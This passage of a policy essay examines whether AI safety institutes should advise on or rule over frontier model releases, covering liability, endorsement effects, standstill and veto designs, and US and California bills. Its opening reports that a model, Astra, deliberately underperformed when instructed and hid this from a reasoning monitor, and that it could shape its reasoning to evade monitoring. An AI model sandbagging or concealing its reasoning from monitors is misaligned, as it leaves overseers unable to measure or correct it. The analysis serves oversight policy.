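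OpenAI also tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform. When told to do so on questions about dangerous knowledge, it lowered its accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning missed the underperformance almost nine times out of ten. The monitor caught the older GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. The experiments show that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, but not that it has done so on its own.

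A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. If Astra attacked outside targets partly because it thought they weren't real, AISI's result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on the real internet. AISI was still investigating when OpenAI launched the model. At the end of the month, AISI published a higher attack rate of 29.2 per cent, possibly from a different version of the test.

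### Do people take a test for an endorsement?

Critics of implied endorsement argue that customers and the public become less cautious once they hear that a government body has tested a model. They also argue that developers can point to the test to deflect blame when something goes wrong.

Some sellers already use the institutes' names this way. CallSphere (2026), which sells AI agents for phone calls and chat, advises buyers to check whether a model is "under a CAISI agreement", then advertises that its own service runs on models from companies that have one. An agreement shows only that a developer has promised CAISI access to its models, not that CAISI tested the model in question or that the model did well. The advertisement shows that a seller expected the connection to impress buyers, though not that buyers believe the claim.

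Government purchasing could strengthen the effect. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI for USAi, a platform run by the US government's purchasing agency. A purchasing officer has to decide whether to buy, so they are likely to treat even a carefully qualified result as a yes or a no.

The best evidence on how people interpret official approval comes from medicine. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported a survey and experiment with almost 3,000 American adults. Thirty-nine per cent wrongly believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25 per cent wrongly believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. In the experiment, participants chose between a drug shown to prevent heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. A short explanation of the difference raised the share choosing the first drug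 from 59 to 71 per cent.

The study partly supports the reply that careful wording prevents false reassurance. The explanation helped, but more than a quarter of those who read it still chose the other drug. The wording also has to include what readers should look for. American dietary supplements carry a general warning that the FDA has not evaluated the maker's claims, but Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded in a 2015 review that such warnings did not reliably get their message across. AISI's statement that its tests don't show a system to be safe resembles the supplement warning more than the study's explanation.

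Specialist readers are less likely to mistake a test for an endorsement. The industry body techUK told its members in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) that AISI's tests were not "stamps" for safe or unsafe systems. Raconteur, a business magazine, warned companies that AI safety "is not guaranteed" even from trusted suppliers. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the differences between the British and American institutes' methods. Large companies with technical staff may therefore understand a test's limits, while small firms that rely on a vendor's sales page do not.

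Another proposed remedy is to grade results, because a scale shows that safety is a matter of degree. Credit ratings are a warning against relying on this. Rating agencies graded mortgage investments on a scale of about 20 steps and insisted that the grades were only opinions, but many investors treated the top grade, AAA, as a guarantee. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Issuers paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a motive to grade generously that AISI doesn't have, but investors would probably have relied on a taxpayer-funded rating even more.

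All this evidence comes from outside AI, so it can't show how strongly AISI's name affects a buyer. An institute could find out cheaply by showing several groups of buyers the same result in different wordings and asking each group what it would allow the model to do. Stating the number of runs and listing the untested dangers might lead to fewer mistakes than a general disclaimer.

### Who answers for a cleared model?

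Suppose AISI reports that it found no serious cyber danger in a model. The developer releases the model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. Patients and the hospital would probably sue the developer first, because it built the model, chose to release it and has the most money. They would have to show that the developer was at fault or the product was defective, and that the model made a real difference to the attack.

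AISI's test would help the developer argue that it had taken reasonable care, but it wouldn't automatically protect the company, as a formal approval might. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared by a quick route, mainly for its resemblance to older devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it rejected claims about a catheter that had gone through the FDA's full safety review, because a federal law on medical devices protected the fully reviewed product. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, an arbiter's ruling could protect developers much more than an adviser's report.

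The institutes are hard to sue in the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on policy choices or misleading statements. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a family had bought a house after a federal agency overvalued it, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim because it arose from a misrepresentation. A company that relied on a mistaken CAISI report would probably face the same obstacle. CAISI's staff are also personally protected, because the government replaces an employee as the defendant in a negligence case about official work.

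This protection is weaker when officials break a binding rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine claimed that officials had licensed it without the test data the law required. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. If a statute barred CAISI from clearing a model after fewer than 100 test runs, and it cleared one after ten, someone harmed by the model would have a better chance in court. Precise rules that make an arbiter's judgments easier to check therefore also make it easier to sue over those judgments.

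Britain has no general rule that protects government departments from negligence claims. A claimant would have to sue the department that AISI belongs to, which has been the Cabinet Office since July 2026, and show that AISI owed the victim a duty of care. Two cases about inspectors suggest how a court might decide:

- In the *Nicholas H* case (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship sail with temporary repairs, and it sank days later. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo.
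- In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal ruled that he owed a duty to a passenger who was injured when it crashed.

A hospital's financial losses look more like the lost cargo, and an injured patient looks more like the passenger. But both inspectors gave an explicit pass, and AISI would argue that it never gave one. Its disclaimer would help, because British courts have let people who give advice "without responsibility" avoid liability for it. Since 1977, however, such notices have not been able to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Parliament could protect AISI further, as it has protected the Financial Conduct Authority, which people can sue for damages only if it acted in bad faith or breached human rights.

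Ministers face blame mainly in Parliament. A minister who had called a model safe based on AISI's report would have to explain that decision, and could lose office without any court finding fault. Under the Commons committee's plan, ministers would set the acceptable level of risk and a regulator would apply it, so MPs would have to work out whether the ministers' limit, the evidence or the regulator's ruling had been wrong.

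### How blame changes a tester's behaviour

Advisers can be blamed for reassurance they did not clearly give, as happened to six Italian scientists. In March 2009 they met a civil protection official to discuss tremors near L'Aquila. The official told a television interviewer that the tremors were releasing energy and that there was no danger. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official, who had turned an uncertain scientific opinion into reassurance.

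A tester that fears such blame can become too cautious. The institute in the earlier example could flag any model that showed the slightest sign of danger. It might then catch, say, 95 per cent of the models over the line but wrongly flag 40 per cent of the others.

| Policy, for 100 models | Over the line but cleared | Below the line but flagged | Chance that a cleared model is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
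| Original test | 4 | 8 | About 5% |
| Excessively cautious test | 1 | 32 | About 2% |
| No conclusion about any model | None cleared | None flagged | 20%, the same as before testing |

The cautious institute misses three fewer dangerous models but raises 24 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model does compared with a false alarm. The institute's staff may ignore that comparison, because an attack would bring an inquiry, while few people would notice a useful model arriving late. The FDA's drug reviewers face the same imbalance. An adviser's false alarm does less damage than an arbiter's, because the developer can still release the model.

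A tester can also avoid blame by reaching no conclusion. It might publish hundreds of scores and leave readers to work out what they mean, or attach so many caveats that no result could prove it wrong. It has then spent its budget without reducing anyone's uncertainty. The threat of blame can also drive away a government's advisers, as when the head of Italy's commission on major risks resigned in protest after the L'Aquila convictions.

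AISI declined to judge how well monitors could oversee Astra and named the tests it hadn't completed. It still reported that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, a finding that a developer or minister could act on.

An adviser can't escape blame just by leaving the decision to others. Suppose AISI saw a model break out of a test, told only the developer, and said nothing when the model went on sale. If the model later broke into a hospital's network, MPs would ask why AISI had kept quiet, and "we are not a regulator" would be a poor answer. The government faced similar criticism over the fire test it kept confidential before Grenfell. A court might reject a claim against AISI, because British law rarely makes a public body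 liable for failing to prevent harm by someone else. AISI could therefore face less legal risk from staying silent than from giving a mistaken reassurance, but its silence could be much harder to defend in Parliament.

AISI had some protection against this charge in the case of Astra, because OpenAI printed AISI's warning in the system card on launch day. But AISI didn't publish its own account until 25 days later. If an attack had happened in between, AISI would have had to explain why it had left the public warning to the company selling the model.

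## Designs between advice and a veto

No rule specified when AISI should publish its results on Astra or required OpenAI or a minister to respond to them. A legislature could add such rules without letting AISI block a release. At least three designs lie between an institute that advises in private and one that can forbid a launch, each giving the institute's finding more force than the last.

### Five designs

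| Design | Who makes the line judgment | If nobody acts | Appeal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice | The developer, in private | The model launches | None needed, as nothing binds the developer | The institute warns a minister, who needs some other power to act |
| Published finding | The developer, though outsiders can check | The model launches | The developer can correct errors in a draft | The institute publishes a short warning at once |
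| Duty to answer | The developer, in public and with reasons | The model launches, and the developer pays a fine for its silence | The answer itself | The developer must answer within a day |
| Standstill | The institute provisionally, then a minister or regulator | The law must choose between release and a longer block | A quick hearing, then a court | The standstill also covers models already in use |
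| Veto | The institute | The model stays blocked | A tribunal or court | The institute stops the model itself |

The entries on appeals and emergencies are choices that a sensible law might make, and a legislature could choose differently.

Britain already requires organisations to respond to coroners' warnings about preventable deaths. A coroner who sees a danger that could kill more people must report it to the company or public body that could remove it. The recipient normally has 56 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The coroner can't order any change, and the rules set no penalty for a late or missing reply.

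American merger law has used a standstill since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but if they do nothing, the merger can go ahead. To block it, they normally have to go to court.

### Ten days before a launch

An invented case shows how the designs differ. A developer plans to launch a model on 11 March. The government has set the cyber line at a 50 per cent success rate on a simulated company network. By 1 March the model has succeeded in 6 of the institute's 10 runs, so the 95 per cent interval for its success rate is again 26 to 88 per cent. If every success rate was equally likely before testing, the chance that the model is over the line is about 73 per cent. Another 90 runs would take until 22 March.

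The finding could be too high or too low. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would still complete 6 or more runs by chance in about one test in six. The finding would be too low if the institute's computing budget limited the model's performance and a well-funded attacker would succeed nine times in ten.

If the advice is confidential, the institute sends its result, 6 of 10, to the developer and a minister on 2 March. The developer decides what the result means, and the launch goes ahead unless the developer chooses otherwise. An overestimate does little damage, because the developer can run more tests and set the result aside, but an underestimate is more dangerous, because outside researchers never see it and can't point out that the computing budget was too small.

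An institute that publishes might give the developer two days to correct errors, then release the result on 4 March without details that would help an attacker. Banks and hospitals would have a week to strengthen their defences, and researchers could question the budget. The developer could still launch on time. If the finding is too high, the developer may lose a large contract partly through bad luck, and a correction on 22 March would probably get less attention than the original warning.

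Under a duty to answer, the developer would have until, say, 9 March to publish whether it accepts the finding, what precautions it will take, and why it should launch before the other 90 runs are finished. It might promise to limit hacking tasks to verified security workers until 22 March, which would do it little harm if the finding turned out to be too high. If the finding is too low, those precautions may be too weak, and nobody would have the power to reject them. The developer could also publish two pages of vague assurances. A law could make that harder by listing the questions the developer must answer, and after an attack, a court could compare the answers with the developer's internal records.

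Under a standstill, the finding blocks the launch for, say, 30 days, until 31 March. The institute finishes testing on 22 March, which leaves a minister or regulator nine days to decide. If the total comes to 42 of 100, the chance that the model is over the line falls to about 6 per cent, and the minister could allow its release 11 days late. But if the computing budget was too small, the extra runs would have the same flaw, and the minister would allow the release of a dangerous model with more confidence.

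The law would also have to say how sure the institute must be before it starts a standstill. If "probably over the line" is enough, about a quarter of the standstills based on a result like this one, 6 out of 10, would stop a model that is below the line. If the institute must be 95 per cent sure, this result would not be enough to start a standstill.

The minister may also fail to decide by 31 March. Releasing the model automatically would protect the developer from a slow or hostile government, but it would let a minister allow a dangerous model onto the market by doing nothing. Extending the hold automatically would let the minister keep a product off the market without giving a reason. As a compromise, the law could give verified users access on 31 March and keep the public version on hold.

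With a veto, the institute rules on 1 March that the model is over the line, and the developer can't launch until the institute withdraws the ruling or a court overturns it. If the finding is too high, the institute has to admit after 22 March that it delayed a launch by mistake, which its staff may be reluctant to do. A court could check whether the institute followed its own procedures but would struggle to judge the test. If the finding is too low, the institute may allow a release with weak safeguards, customers will take this as official approval, and no minister or regulator will have a duty to look again.

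### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act combines a standstill with something close to a veto. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November. Gottheimer had objected to the voluntary June order as soon as Trump signed it. In a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he accepted that responsible companies had cooperated after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warned that the government could not trust that such cooperation would always be the norm.

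According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill tells the Commerce Department to write rules for the most powerful models. Before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, developers would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after adopting the NSA's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline.

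In the invented case, the NSA might have received the model on 9 February, so that the first 30 days of its review ended on the planned launch date. On 1 March it could recommend identity checks for users who want help with hacking, and the developer could launch on time by adopting them. Or the NSA could extend the review to 10 April and finish the other 90 runs. If it hadn't completed the review by then, the developer could launch anyway.

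This default puts pressure on the NSA to hire enough testers. Suppose it can review two models at a time, each review takes 30 days, and five developers submit a model on the same day. The NSA would finish the first four by day 60, which is also its deadline for the fifth. The fifth developer could then release its model without a completed review, even if it was the most dangerous of the five.

If the bill lets the NSA recommend withholding a model altogether, the agency's advice would work as a veto whenever it finished its review on time. If the NSA could recommend only safeguards, the developer would always have a way to launch. MeriTalk's summary mentions no appeal process, which a developer would need if it thought a recommendation was impossible to follow. It also mentions no emergency procedure, which the public would need if a model became dangerous after release.

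The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Testing can be compulsory without the tester's judgment being binding. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers anyone could use to run a copy of the model. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

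The bill sets no score that a model must reach. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control, then give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures. In the invented case, the developer could read a report of 6 runs in 10 and still launch on 11 March. The design is close to confidential advice, except that the developer can't refuse the test. The bill also sets no time limit for testing, so if taking part means waiting for the report, a slow department could delay a launch for months without ruling against it.

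The bill would postpone the choice between adviser and arbiter. Within 360 days of its passage, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill selects models by the computing used to train them, and the energy secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval.

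Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It appears to have gone no further, and it too will lapse in January.

An earlier bill would have created an outright veto. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. Its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

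The Congress that meets in January may be more willing to act. After the November elections, 80,000 Hours, a group that campaigns on AI risks, counted at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a bill that every Democrat supported might need about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The group thinks emergency shutdown powers might attract that much support but doubts that stricter rules would.

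### California's emergency power

California's plan deals with a model that is already causing trouble. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that he ordered officials and outside experts on 18 September 2026 to study a similar requirement. Their report came out in mid-November. A state agency wrote it in consultation with four experts and the state's emergency service, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

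The report proposes letting state officials halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger had passed. The emergency service would then investigate what had happened.

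Jefferson Public Radio adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes several layers of intervention. For example, an official might first order a developer to cut an agent's internet access, and halt the whole model only if that failed.

In the invented case, these powers would probably not apply on 1 March. A 73 per cent chance that the model is over a line is a good reason for caution, but the model isn't yet in use, and the developer hasn't refused to contain anything. Existing California law defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, which is far more harm than a break-in at one company would cause. If agents using the model attacked a city's water supply in April, the state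 could act within hours. None of the five designs would allow that response if their powers ended at launch.

The main danger of an emergency power is that officials might use it on weak evidence. A court can limit the damage by suspending the order, but hospitals or companies that rely on the model may lose access to it before a judge hears the case. The proposal to use the least restrictive measure would help, as would requiring officials to give the court their evidence within a day or two.

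California has no shutdown power yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress could still override the state. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a draft federal bill would block state laws on AI development for three years. House members have also proposed a federal power to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

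### Delay, leaks and foreign competitors

Delay is the most obvious drawback of a standstill. Full 60-day reviews of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out within about five months, would have totaled 180 days. The actual delay would be shorter if the government tested each model while the developer was still preparing it for sale. But the American AI Security Act also covers substantial modifications, so a broad definition of "substantial" could force a developer to wait before making routine improvements, including ones that make a model safer.

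A standstill can also have exceptions. During the June restrictions on Anthropic, the Commerce Department let roughly 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 before lifting the controls, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Defenders could use the model to find flaws in their software while the government considered the risk from other users. But each exception creates another place where a thief could get access.

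Compulsory testing increases the risk of leaks because more people handle the model and the results. The most serious leak would be of the model's weights, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand. An institute can usually avoid holding the weights by testing the model on the developer's servers. The findings are also sensitive, because news that a launch is in doubt could move share prices and a detailed report could give attackers ideas. These risks justify keeping the group of testers small and briefly delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy.

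Another objection is that foreign developers would catch up while American or British ones waited. CAISI estimated in July that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks. A 60-day hold on the next American model would halve that lead in public availability, but the research lead would shrink less because the developer could keep working on its next model. The developer would still lose two months of sales, which would leave it less money for research.

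Domestic rules can cover foreign developers that sell in the same market. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would go further and ban publicly downloadable Chinese models from federal devices. But it would not stop companies or criminals from using them.

### Models that anyone can download

A shutdown order has little effect once people have downloaded a model's weights. In the invented case, the developer of a hosted model could launch on 11 March, see the new results on 22 March, and switch off the hacking features that afternoon. The developer of a downloadable model could not switch them off in copies people already had. The case for a standstill is therefore stronger before an open release than before a hosted one, even with the same test result.

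The Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats an open release as deployment, so an American developer would have to take part in testing first. The law would be much harder to enforce against a developer in China that published its weights on a foreign website. A veto over such a model would achieve no more than a published finding, and an institute would do better to warn the likely victims quickly. Researchers can study open models and small companies can adapt them cheaply, so a standstill should last only as long as the tests take.

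### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Private testers might make a government arbiter unnecessary. In September, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for a market in AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors. The November report would go further, with the state setting baseline standards and licensed auditors turning them into tests. Auditors would send regulators their unredacted findings, and the state could revoke the licence of any auditor that wasn't independent or competent enough.

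A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes a similar approach. Licensed private organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework and governance are adequate. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and in committee. This kind of assessment would not replace a judgment about whether a model has crossed a line, because an auditor could find a framework adequate even though a particular model was close to the line.

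Other evaluators would work inside the company. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* (New Jersey 101.5, with text from the Associated Press) reports that Anthropic planned to offer the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. In an order he signed that month, Newsom asked whether California should require such an arrangement, with an independent organisation based in each lab, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

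In the invented case, embedded evaluators might notice the model's hacking ability in January, while it was still in training, which would give them weeks instead of ten days to run more tests. They could also see an agent escape its restrictions inside the company, which a government test just before launch would miss. But they still couldn't stop the launch on 11 March. If their access was voluntary, the developer could end it, and a strict confidentiality agreement might prevent them from warning anyone outside.

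Gottheimer doubts that private testers can replace government reviews, because the testers lack the staff and security clearances. A tester without clearance can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network but may not know which real networks a hostile state is trying to enter. More funding and clearances for selected staff would narrow that gap.

Private testers can make binding judgments under some conditions. In Britain, private garages carry out the yearly MOT roadworthiness test. The government writes the standard and authorises the garages, and an owner who disagrees with a failed result can appeal to a government agency. This works because the standard is detailed and most checks are routine. Even so, drivers can choose a garage they expect to be lenient. AI auditors would have far vaguer standards and far richer customers, so California has good reason to consider assigning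 auditors itself instead of letting AI companies choose them.

Private testing would also still need public officials to act on the results. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group. He thinks relying on private verifiers is less risky than going without them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that without federal workers to enforce it, such a law would be "just words on paper". In California's plan, auditors would take over much of the testing, but state officials would set the standards and decide when to shut a model down.
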